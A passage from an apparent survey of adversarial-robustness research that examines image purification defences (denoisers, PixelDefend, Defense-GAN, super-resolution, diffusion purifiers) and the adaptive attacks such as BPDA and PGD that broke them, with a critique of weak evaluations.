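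The perturbations also worked against the defender's own autoencoders, succeeding on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Their average length was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.45 shifts each value by about two levels out of 255. Autoencoders with the same design and similar training data evidently share many weaknesses, so the attacker doesn't need the defender's copies.

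Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier trained to convert attacked images into clean ones. They attacked the purifier and classifier together, with full knowledge of both, and succeeded every time. The purifier moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. It also darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn. This contradicts the premise that a purifier's output lies close to the original image, at least for inputs that an attacker has chosen.

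### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences at ICLR 2018 replaced the single pass through a network with a long computation, which is much harder to differentiate.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used PixelCNN, a model that treats an image as a sequence of colour values. For each value, PixelCNN assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible levels, based on the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the probability of the whole image. Attacked CIFAR-10 images had much lower probabilities than clean ones, even when the changes were about 3% of the range of colour values. Random noise also lowered the probability but did little harm to the classifier, so low probability alone doesn't explain why attacks work.

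PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order and replaces each value with the most probable level within a set distance of the original. This is a greedy approximation, because finding the most probable image within that distance would take far too long. Song and colleagues reported that the defence raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against their strongest attack from 32% to 70%. Their attacks used the classifier's weights but did not optimise through the purifier.

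Differentiating through PixelDefend means working back through 3,072 successive choices. Each choice picks a maximum, which has no useful gradient, and gradients tend to vanish over so many steps. Song and colleagues dismissed an end-to-end attack for these reasons and because of the computation it would need. BPDA avoids the problem by substituting a simpler function for PixelDefend when computing gradients. The identity function is a natural choice because PixelDefend keeps every value close to where it started. With this attack and perturbations of up to 0.031, or about 8/255, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported for this setting. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

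Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built their purifier from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator G, which turns a short code z into an image, against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the code whose picture is closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

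The search takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps from each of several random starting codes. The classifier then receives G(z*), so it only labels pictures that the generator can produce. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search would make gradient attacks difficult.

They tested this by differentiating through the entire search. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled their most vulnerable model on 30% of images and their strongest on under 5%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, since it could replace one digit with another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore concluded that the long search had broken the gradient.

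They tested the idea of projection separately from Defense-GAN's implementation of it. Since a perfect projector would not alter an image that G can produce, they started from the code whose image was closest to a clean digit and adjusted it until the classifier made a mistake, while keeping the image close to the original. This always worked, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy. The changes were only 1.46 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. The attack avoids the broken gradient because it has to differentiate through G only once.

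The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search is imperfect and often returns a different picture from the one it received. A BPDA attack on the actual search reduced accuracy to 55%, using perturbations with a normalised l2 size of up to about 0.005. That is a total length of about 4 across the 784 pixels, well above the average of 2.25 that broke MagNet. The 55% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and it seems to come from errors in the projection rather than from projection itself. Samangouei and colleagues had tested only digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing.

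### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues wanted a denoiser for full-sized ImageNet photographs. They first tried a convolutional autoencoder, but it lost so much fine detail that clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They replaced it with a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of the same size that carry fine detail past the narrow middle. The U-net also estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, instead of redrawing the whole picture. Clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%.

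The U-net was trained to minimise the average difference in pixel values between the denoised image and the clean one. At a budget of 16/255, it reduced this difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy on those images went from 14.4% without the denoiser to 13.8% with it. The autoencoder left a difference more than twice as large, yet accuracy with it was 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover perturbation through the classifier. At each layer l they compared the activations f_l, the numbers that the layer passes on, for the clean image x and the denoised image x̂:

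E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The error left after denoising was small at the pixels but grew layer by layer through the classifier. At the top layer, it was close to the error for the attacked image without denoising, and far above the error from random noise. This is called error amplification. For example, if each of ten layers enlarged the relative error by 30%, an error of 1% would grow to about 14%. A pixel loss weights all leftover changes of the same size equally, but the classifier responds much more strongly to some changes than to others, and an attacker chooses the ones that affect it strongly.

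Their solution was to measure the loss at the classifier's activations instead of the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

During training, the clean and denoised images both go through the classifier. The gradient of the loss goes back through the classifier into the denoiser, but training updates only the denoiser's weights. The method needs no labels. For layer l, Liao and colleagues tried the last convolutional layer and the logits (the raw scores for each class), and preferred the logits. They named the result the high-level representation guided denoiser.

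The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that ignore the denoiser. Ensemble adversarial training, the leading alternative at the time, trains the classifier itself on perturbations made with several networks.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| U-net with pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |
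| U-net with logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

The guided denoiser also needed much less training than ensemble adversarial training. It used 30,000 clean images, from which Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked ones, and fewer than 30 passes through the data. Ensemble adversarial training used all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and about 200 passes. A denoiser guided by one classifier could also protect another. At 16/255, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet, a different type of network, from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. A denoiser trained on only 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes still gave 65.7% accuracy on the other 250.

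However, the guided denoiser's output was further from the clean image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image had been. Liao and colleagues found that the denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a new pattern that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. They describe the denoiser as an "anti-adversarial transformer". Its success therefore gives little evidence about whether moving images back to the natural-image manifold is a good defence.

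The method came first of 107 teams in the defence track of a competition that Google Brain ran at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The organisers tested each team's defence on 5,000 new images, using 156 attacks that the teams had submitted. Liao and colleagues entered four classifiers, each with its own guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. Their entry scored 0.953, against 0.924 for the runner-up, and took about half as long per evaluation as the next-fastest entry in the top five. The competition covered a broad range of attacks, but they were made for other targets, so it was a poor test of what an attacker with access to this denoiser could do.

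### Why ordinary PGD was enough

Athalye and Carlini ran that missing test. They applied standard PGD, unmodified, to the denoiser and classifier together, and it reduced the guided denoiser to 0% accuracy at 4/255, the smaller budget in the table. The attack also made the system return a randomly chosen wrong label for every image.

The guided denoiser was the easiest of these defences to break because an attacker could compute its gradient directly. MagNet kept its weights secret, PixelDefend had no useful gradient, and Defense-GAN ran a long search that degraded the gradient. The guided denoiser is a U-net, an ordinary network that is differentiable at nearly every point and uses no randomness, so standard software can compute the exact gradient of the denoiser and classifier together in one backward pass. Training already sends gradients back through the classifier and into the denoiser,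 and the attacker only has to continue them to the pixels.

A usable gradient lets an attacker find a defence's weaknesses quickly, but it does not create them. Adversarially trained classifiers also have usable gradients, and they keep part of their accuracy under PGD. The guided denoiser's weaknesses came from its training data, which consisted of perturbations made against classifiers with no denoiser in front, so it was never trained on the inputs that an attack on the combined system produces. The denoiser also tended to add patterns that strongly affect the classifier. This may have helped the attacker, who could steer those patterns towards the wrong label.

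Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against black-box attacks matter more. Athalye and Carlini replied that, in their experience, defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet supports this reply, since they broke the defence without access to its weights.

### Training the purifier against its own attacker

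If the training data caused the failure, the obvious fix is to train the purifier on attacks against the whole system. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They put purifiers in front of classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, so a purifier could reduce the robustness a classifier already had.

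When PGD attacks were computed through the whole system, including any purifier, adding the guided denoiser cut one classifier's accuracy from 43.3% to 7.9%, and adding APE-GAN cut it to 27.4%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem. The purifiers also moved attacked images further from the originals, much as Carlini and Wagner had found. In one example, the average distance rose from 7.5 before purification to 18.7 after it.

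Retraining the guided denoiser and APE-GAN on attacks against the combined system helped, but did not fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the training loss as well. At each step their method does the following:

1. Find a perturbation, within the budget, that most changes the internal features of the combined system.
2. Run the perturbed image through the purifier and the classifier.
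3. Update the purifier, but not the classifier, to correct the label, keep the classifier's features close to those for the clean image, and keep the pixels close to the original.

The pixel term mainly helps the purifier to work with other classifiers. Without the terms for labels and features, robustness drops sharply.

With this purifier, the same classifier was 41.7% accurate under PGD, slightly worse than with no purifier. The purifier also lowered the accuracy of two other adversarially trained classifiers by 1.8 percentage points each. In a variant, the purifier was trained together with another classifier and then moved to the first one, which reached 43.9%, 0.6 points higher than with no purifier.

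Joint training therefore repaired nearly all the damage that earlier purifiers had done, but added almost nothing to the robustness the classifiers already had from adversarial training. The purifier raised the first classifier's clean accuracy from 82.4% to 83.7%, a small gain given that it required a second network and another round of adversarial training. Joint training also gave up the original appeal of purifiers, which was that they needed no knowledge of the attack.

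### Purifying with an untrained network

A trained purifier is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. The deep image prior uses no training data. It takes a convolutional network with random weights, feeds it fixed random noise, and adjusts the weights until the output matches one given image. Such networks tend to reproduce natural structure before fine noise. If the given image is adversarial, the classifier often labels an intermediate output correctly, but later outputs become adversarial as the network reproduces the perturbation. The defence has to stop adjusting the weights before this happens, and it is difficult to know when.

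Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, used the classifier to decide. They save 200 images from the sequence of reconstructions, label each one, and look for places where the label changes between neighbours. At each of the last 15 such places they mix the two images to find a point x_b on the boundary between the labels, and then push it away from the attacked image x:

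x_new = x_b + 0.5 · (x_b − x)

The classifier receives the average of these new images. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 83.1% when PGD at 8/255 targeted only the classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.9% to 85.6%.

Ding and colleagues also tested their method against attackers who knew of the defence, using BPDA with the identity function in place of the defence when computing gradients, at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 4/255 and 8/255, their method was more accurate than its rivals by margins from about 10 percentage points (over an earlier deep image prior defence) to about 50 points (over a super-resolution defence). It also did better than the others against an attack that uses only the system's labels and makes up to 2,500 queries.

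This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the earlier defences. The BPDA results use only 15 steps, and the attack as described doesn't average over the random noise and starting weights. The stand-in also ignores the rule that chooses the final image. If the label never changes along the sequence, the method averages the last 15 saved reconstructions, which by then closely resemble the attacked image. An attacker could exploit this with a smooth perturbation that the network copies early, so that the wrong label appears at the start and stays. Whether such a perturbation fits in a budget of 8/255 is an open question, but a convincing test would have to look for one.

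### A denoiser from 2025

Much newer work has the same gap in testing. In *Trans-defense* (2025), Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues built a denoiser from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It uses a wavelet transform to separate an image's coarse structure from its fine detail, where they found most of the perturbation, then rebuilds the image from both. They then froze the trained denoiser and retrained the classifier on denoised adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, they report 74.8% accuracy under PGD without the retraining and 83.3% with it. The undefended classifier reaches 92.1% on clean images.

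They tested four gradient attacks, including PGD, but report none that optimises through the denoiser. The comparison figures also suggest a weak test. In their table, an adversarially trained classifier keeps 64.8% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.05, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 46% with a budget of 0.031. If both budgets use the usual scale from 0 to 1, the newer attack is much less effective despite being allowed larger changes.

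Pramanick and colleagues cite MagNet, Defense-GAN, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser, but none of the papers that broke them. Like the guided denoiser, their denoiser appears to be differentiable from end to end and to use no randomness, so the unmodified PGD attack of 2018 should apply to it. Until someone runs that attack, the 83.3% measures resistance only to an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser.

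## Does super-resolution remove adversarial perturbations?

Mustafa and colleagues did not have to choose training data because they trained nothing. Their purifier combines a standard wavelet denoiser with EDSR, a ready-made super-resolution network, and passes the result to an unmodified ImageNet classifier. It beat the four other input transformations they tested, mostly in tests where the attacker did not know about the purifier.

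### From wavelets to a larger picture

The defence handles every image in five steps:

1. Separate brightness from colour, and apply a wavelet transform. This rewrites the picture as a set of coefficients, each of which measures how strongly the picture varies at one place, scale and direction.
2. Shrink the coefficients, which sets the smallest ones to zero.
3. Invert the transform to get an ordinary picture back.
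4. Double the width and height with EDSR.
5. Classify the enlarged picture.

The classifiers can accept a larger image because they average each feature over the whole image before the final layer. Mustafa and colleagues expect this averaging to weaken any remaining perturbation.

The shrinking rule in step 2 is called soft thresholding. It replaces each coefficient w with

D(w) = max(0, 1 − t/|w|) · w

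A coefficient smaller than the threshold t becomes zero, and a larger one moves towards zero by t. A method called BayesShrink sets a separate threshold for each sub-band, the group of coefficients that share a scale and direction:

t = σ_ρ² / σ_x, where σ_x² = σ_w² − σ_ρ²

Here σ_ρ is the assumed strength of the noise, σ_w² is the mean square of the coefficients in the sub-band, and σ_x is the resulting estimate of how much the clean coefficients vary. If the assumed noise accounts for all the variation, t equals the largest coefficient and every coefficient in the sub-band becomes zero. Mustafa and colleagues set σ_ρ to 0.04, or about 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

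Suppose the coefficients for fine detail have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then σ_x is 0.03 and t is 0.053, so a coefficient of 0.05 becomes zero and one of 0.2 shrinks to 0.147. In a coarser sub-band with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is only 0.008, and a coefficient of 0.2 hardly changes. The filter therefore removes faint detail and keeps strong structure.

BayesShrink assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. An adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian, and Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on both the image and the classifier's loss.

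### The grey-box results

For each of three classifiers, Mustafa and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defence was 100%. They crafted the attacks against the classifier alone, then ran the attacked images through the purifier. The table shows the results for Inception-v3, including those for each half of the purifier by itself.

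FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one gradient step, and I-FGSM takes several. DI²-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing gradients, and MDI²-FGSM adds momentum, which carries over part of each step to the next. The multi-step versions all had a budget of 16/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

| Attack | No defence | Wavelets only | EDSR only | Both |
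|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.5% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| I-FGSM | 11.4% | 76.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| DI²-FGSM | 1.4% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| MDI²-FGSM | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 31.7% |

The rise from 0.8% to 96.0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack is the most striking result, but this attack is also easy to undo. It searches for the smallest perturbation, so it tends to leave the image just across the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any further change may move it back.

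The purifier did much worse against the two attacks that resize the image at random. Averaging over random sizes is a form of EOT, and it favours perturbations that survive a change of scale. Resizing is also one of the purifier's main steps, so the attacks prepared the perturbation for it even though the attackers knew nothing about the purifier. The other defences did even worse against MDI²-FGSM. Prakash and colleagues' Pixel Deflection kept 21.9% accuracy, while JPEG compression, random resizing and a method that rebuilds the image from patches each kept at most 5.8%.

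The benefits were much smaller in later grey-box tests. *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues, 2021) used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and added JPEG compression before the wavelet step. Against PGD, the version with EDSR raised the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a small classifier, from 6.0% to 32.5%. Against a stronger variant of PGD, the best accuracy with any super-resolution network was about 52% for ResNet-50 and 72% for Inception-v3.

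Ding and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, using a ResNet-101 classifier. With the defence, the classifier kept 49.3% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but its clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 73.3%. Mustafa and colleagues had earlier used 1,000 images from the same competition with Inception-v3, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 90.9%. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 45.2%, so the defence would do more harm than good unless attacks were common.

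This gap probably comes partly from differences in classifiers and image sizes, and partly from differences in attack strength. Mustafa and colleagues' I-FGSM attack at 16/255 left an undefended classifier with 10.1% accuracy on the competition images, while Ding and colleagues' PGD attack left theirs with 0% at only 2/255.

### How much does plain enlargement do?

EDSR contributes much more than the wavelet filter in every row of the table. But EDSR both enlarges the picture and adds detail learned from photographs, and the table doesn't show how much each of these helps.

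Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each pixel into a two-by-two block, so it enlarges the image without adding detail. On the competition images, it raised accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.3% to 82.5%, about nine-tenths of the gain from EDSR, which reached 90.5%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images less, to 94.9% compared with 90.4% for EDSR.

Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into four cannot remove a perturbation, because every attacked pixel value is still there. The defence must work by changing the perturbation's scale. Each of the classifier's filters covers a fixed number of pixels, so after enlargement it covers a smaller part of the scene, and a pattern fitted to the original scale no longer has the same effect.

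Learned detail matters more against stronger attacks. Against MDI²-FGSM, accuracy was 16.1% with copying and 26.1% with EDSR. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a larger difference against PGD on MobileNet-V2, with 15.9% for copying and 32.5% for EDSR. Tiny super-resolution networks did about as well as EDSR.

One comparison suggests that another step also helped. Mustafa and colleagues enlarged images by the nearest-neighbour method and then shrank them the same way. This should return exactly the original pixels, but accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.3% to 44.4%.

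Some of the gains credited to super-resolution may come from rounding or file compression when the experiment stored its images. The code released by Mustafa and colleagues takes JPEG files as input to EDSR, and JPEG compression alone gave 76.3% against the same attack. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, found that converting attacked images back to ordinary pixel values restored about 38% accuracy.

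In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested resampling that shifts an image without enlarging it. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8/255, then shifted each image by one and a half pixels in both directions. Accuracy was 0.93% with nearest-neighbour sampling, which only moves existing pixel values, and 42.3% with bilinear sampling, which at a half-pixel offset averages four neighbouring pixels equally and so slightly blurs the image. The blur also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 85.2%.

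These tests suggest that changing the scale of the image and averaging nearby pixels can each disrupt an attack with little computation and without a model of natural images. EDSR adds some benefit to both, but its contribution is much smaller than the headline figure of 96.0% suggests.

### Larger is not better

Mustafa and colleagues chose the scale factor by testing 500 images with Inception-v3:

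| Enlargement | Clean images | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 97.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 3× | 79.0% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| 4× | 59.2% | 58.8% | 58.9% |

At 4×, the classifier does about equally badly on attacked and clean images, because the defence disrupts the picture as well as the perturbation. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy is therefore misleading on its own, since it is smallest at the worst setting in the table.

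Mustafa and colleagues attribute the loss to the high-frequency detail that EDSR adds at larger scales. A simpler cause may be that objects appear three or four times as large as in the classifier's training images. Testing nearest-neighbour enlargement at these scales would help separate the two explanations, but they report it only at 2×.

### Do the restored images lie on the manifold?

To test their manifold explanation, Mustafa and colleagues retrained part of Inception-v3 on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. The resulting detector told the two apart with 99.6% accuracy, and it labelled about 91% of restored images as clean.

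This is good evidence that restoration removes or hides the features the detector used to detect an attack, but weak evidence that the restored images lie on the natural-image manifold. The detector could only label images as clean or attacked, and its training included no images with other kinds of damage. It could therefore label an image with unnatural detail from EDSR as clean because the image did not look attacked. A better test would have included blurred, noisy and badly enlarged images, to check that the detector did not also label those as clean.

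A "clean" verdict is also weak evidence that the classifier will label the image correctly. Inception-v3 labelled about 83% of restored images correctly, averaged over the nine attacks in the main test. If the detector saw a similar mixture, at least 8% of the restored images passed as clean but were mislabelled. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) describes an extreme case from a different threat, in which super-resolution networks with tampered weights produce high-quality images that classifiers mislabel.

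If EDSR reliably moved its input back to the manifold, small perturbations should have little effect on its output. Choi, Zhang and colleagues attacked a smaller version of EDSR in *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization* and found that such perturbations can have a large effect. The attack changed each input value by at most 4 levels on the 0–255 scale, but the enlarged image changed by a root mean square of about 6.7 levels, so the network had amplified the perturbation.

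Choi and colleagues traced this to internal features that respond strongly to edges and other fine detail. Adding a penalty during training reduced the change in the output to about 2.3 levels. Their attack targeted the super-resolution network itself, so it shows that an attacker who knows about EDSR can find perturbations that EDSR amplifies, but not what EDSR does to a perturbation made for a classifier.

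### Attacks that take the defence into account

Wavelet denoising is only a small obstacle to an attacker in practice, although Mustafa and colleagues argue that it makes the purifier non-differentiable and therefore hard to attack. With the threshold held fixed, soft thresholding has a slope of 0 for small coefficients and 1 for large ones, much like the units in most neural networks. EDSR is an ordinary network with an exact gradient. An attacker can therefore run PGD through the whole system, as Athalye and Carlini did with the guided denoiser.

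Athalye and Carlini's attack on their other target, Pixel Deflection, is a more direct reason for caution. Prakash and colleagues replace random pixels and then apply soft wavelet denoising, the same kind of filter that Mustafa and colleagues adopted. The filter did not stop Athalye and Carlini, who needed BPDA only for the pixel replacement. They made the system return a chosen wrong label for 97% of images, counting an image only if the attack worked in nine out of ten runs.

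Mustafa and colleagues tested attackers who knew both the denoising process and the super-resolution model. The results are for the competition images, on which the defended system was 90.9% accurate when there was no attack.

| Attack | Budget | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2/255 | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| FGSM | 5/255 | 79.9% | 49.5% |
| FGSM | 10/255 | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| I-FGSM | 16/255 | 90.1% | 30.7% |
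| I-FGSM with momentum | 16/255 | 89.8% | 30.6% |

When the attacker knows the purifier, accuracy against I-FGSM falls by about two-thirds. But the same paper concludes that BPDA and EOT "fail to substantially break" the defence, and reports that PGD with EOT at 8/255 lowers accuracy by only 8.9%.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. A single white-box step at 5/255 cut accuracy from 90.9% to 49.5%, so an attack with many steps and a larger perturbation limit should do at least as much damage. Most likely, the BPDA and EOT attacks were working badly. Wavelet denoising and EDSR are deterministic, so EOT had nothing useful to average. Mustafa and colleagues also don't report the number of steps or the gradient approximation they used for BPDA, and either can determine whether the attack works.

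The 30.7% is probably too high as well, because the I-FGSM attack seems weak. The same method left an undefended classifier with 10.1% accuracy, when a strong attack at 16/255 should leave almost none. In the white-box test, it lowered accuracy only about five points further than a single step at 10/255, although it had several steps and a larger budget.

Mustafa and colleagues give two reasons to think that their defence does not mask gradients. The first is that attacks with several steps succeed more often than those with one, but the evidence they cite comes from undefended classifiers. The second is that white-box attacks succeed more often than grey-box ones, which shows that some useful gradient passes through the defence, but a stronger attack could still do much better.

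There is little independent evidence from adaptive attacks. Under BPDA, this super-resolution defence trailed Ding and colleagues' own method by about 50 percentage points, but it was already 40 points behind on clean images, so most of that gap may have nothing to do with the attack. Because their method had a clean accuracy of 85.6%, the 50-point gap suggests that the super-resolution defence kept at most about 36% accuracy under attack. No independent group appears to have published a full white-box attack on the ImageNet version. The code page lists scripts for denoising, enlarging and measuring accuracy, but none for the white-box attacks, so anyone repeating those tests has to rebuild the attacks.

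### Super-resolved images as training data

Mustafa and colleagues also used super-resolution to train a more robust classifier. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, enlarged the attacked images with a super-resolution network, and trained a classifier on clean, attacked and super-resolved images. Sharma (2021), in *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses*, repeated the method with a smaller classifier and got similar results. Both tests used white-box attacks, and the table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

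| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With super-resolved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, FGSM | 36.5% | 44.3% | 48.5% |
| Sharma, FGSM | 36.9% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, PGD | 6.0% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Sharma, PGD | 6.1% | 8.2% | 10.4% |

The gains are consistent, but the classifier still has little robustness against PGD. With ten equally common classes, giving every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did far better at a larger budget. The weak results here probably come from training on FGSM, since a classifier can learn to resist one large step without resisting many small ones.

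Adding super-resolved images to the training data did improve accuracy on clean images. Mustafa and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered this accuracy from 90.8% to 84.5%, and that the added images raised it to 87.4%. They did not compare this with adding blurred or plainly enlarged images, so the benefit may come from more varied training data.

### Networks trained to remove attacks

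If training on super-resolution doesn't teach a network to remove perturbations, training it directly to remove them should help. Cao and colleagues tested this with a network that uses EDSR's design to extract features and then predicts the colour at any point in the image. They trained versions of it to reproduce clean images, enlarge small ones, fill in missing areas, remove Gaussian noise, or remove adversarial perturbations. The version trained to remove adversarial perturbations gave the best defence.

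Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) had already built a similar purifier, DISCO, with a feature extractor modelled on EDSR. They trained it on 50,000 pairs of attacked and clean images to predict each pixel's clean colour from the features around it. With DISCO, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 89.3% accurate on clean images and 85.6% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, when the attack targeted the classifier but not the purifier.

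Under BPDA, with a different classifier, accuracy was about 47%. Running five copies of the purifier in a row raised it to 57.8%. This increase may overstate the benefit of the extra copies, because BPDA's approximation could become less accurate as the chain gets longer, which would weaken the attack without making the system safer. Each copy is an ordinary network, so an attacker with enough memory could use the exact gradient instead.

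Dai and colleagues use a diffusion model for super-resolution. They argue that older methods pass the perturbation on, because they build the large image by adding detail to the attacked pixels. The diffusion model instead generates the large image from noise, using the small one as a guide. Before running the model, they replace each pixel of an ImageNet photograph with the average of 14 neighbours, leaving out the pixel itself.

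Against AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 41.2% with super-resolution alone, 55.9% with the averaging filter alone, and 67.6% with both. So the filter, a simple blur, outperformed super-resolution even when the super-resolution model was much newer.

In their adaptive test, Dai and colleagues computed gradients only through the diffusion model, leaving out this blur. The filter's code blocks gradients, which they present as an advantage. At 4/255, the defence kept 66.9% accuracy under PGD with EOT. But averaging is easy to differentiate, and an attacker can restore the filter's gradient by rewriting it in a few lines. The 66.9% therefore does not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who optimises through all of it.

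## How do diffusion purifiers work, and what makes them resist attack?

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the attacked image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. Each training step takes a clean image x, picks a time t between 0 and 1 at random, and makes a noisy copy:

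x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value. The number α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1, so the picture fades as the noise grows. The network receives x(t) and t, and learns to predict ε. Dividing its prediction by −√(1 − α(t)) gives an estimate of the score, the gradient that appears in Tweedie's formula.

To generate a picture, a program starts from pure static at t = 1 and works back to t = 0, often in a thousand small steps. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program uses the estimate to make the image slightly cleaner. The usual version also adds a little fresh noise at each step, so two runs from the same static produce different pictures. A deterministic version omits this added noise.

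Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this process into a purifier called DiffPure:

1. Choose a noise level t* well below 1, and add noise to the attacked image using the formula above with t = t*.
2. Run the denoising steps from t* back to 0, with fresh noise at each step.
3. Classify the result.

At t* = 0.1, denoising takes 100 steps. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other researchers had trained and put them in front of ordinary classifiers.

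On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.0% on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's reported clean accuracy was 67.8% and its robust accuracy was 40.9%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later attacks with more accurate gradients brought the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 50%.

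In the same tests, DiffPure also seemed to protect against different types of attack. With a smaller classifier, it kept 70.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks, 70.9% against l2 attacks and 55.0% against attacks that shift pixels sideways. A network adversarially trained on l-infinity attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% respectively.

### Does the noise drown the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues expected the added noise to wash out the perturbation, and proved a theorem in support. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two differ, and is zero only if they are identical:

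D(p_t ‖ q_t) = ∫ p_t(x) log( p_t(x) / q_t(x) ) dx

The theorem states that this divergence never rises as t increases. The proof starts from the equation for how a probability density spreads as noise accumulates, and integrates by parts to find the rate of change:

dD/dt = −½ β(t) ∫ p_t(x) ‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dx

Here β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). The integrand is nonnegative, so the divergence never increases.

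How far α(t) falls depends on the noise schedule. The standard schedule raises β linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. Its integral up to t = 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α(0.1) is e^(−0.1095), or about 0.90. At t = 0.1, the purifier therefore keeps 95% of the image's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.

Pixel values in these models usually run from −1 to 1, so this noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6, about a fifth of that standard deviation.

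The noise hides the perturbation in any single value, but not across the whole image. Suppose someone who knows the clean image and the perturbation subtracts the faded clean image from the noisy one, flips the sign of every value where the perturbation was negative, and adds up all 3,072 values. If the attacker used the full budget everywhere, the perturbation contributes 3,072 × 7.6, or about 23,300, to the sum. The noise mostly cancels, and its contribution has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 41, or about 2,300.

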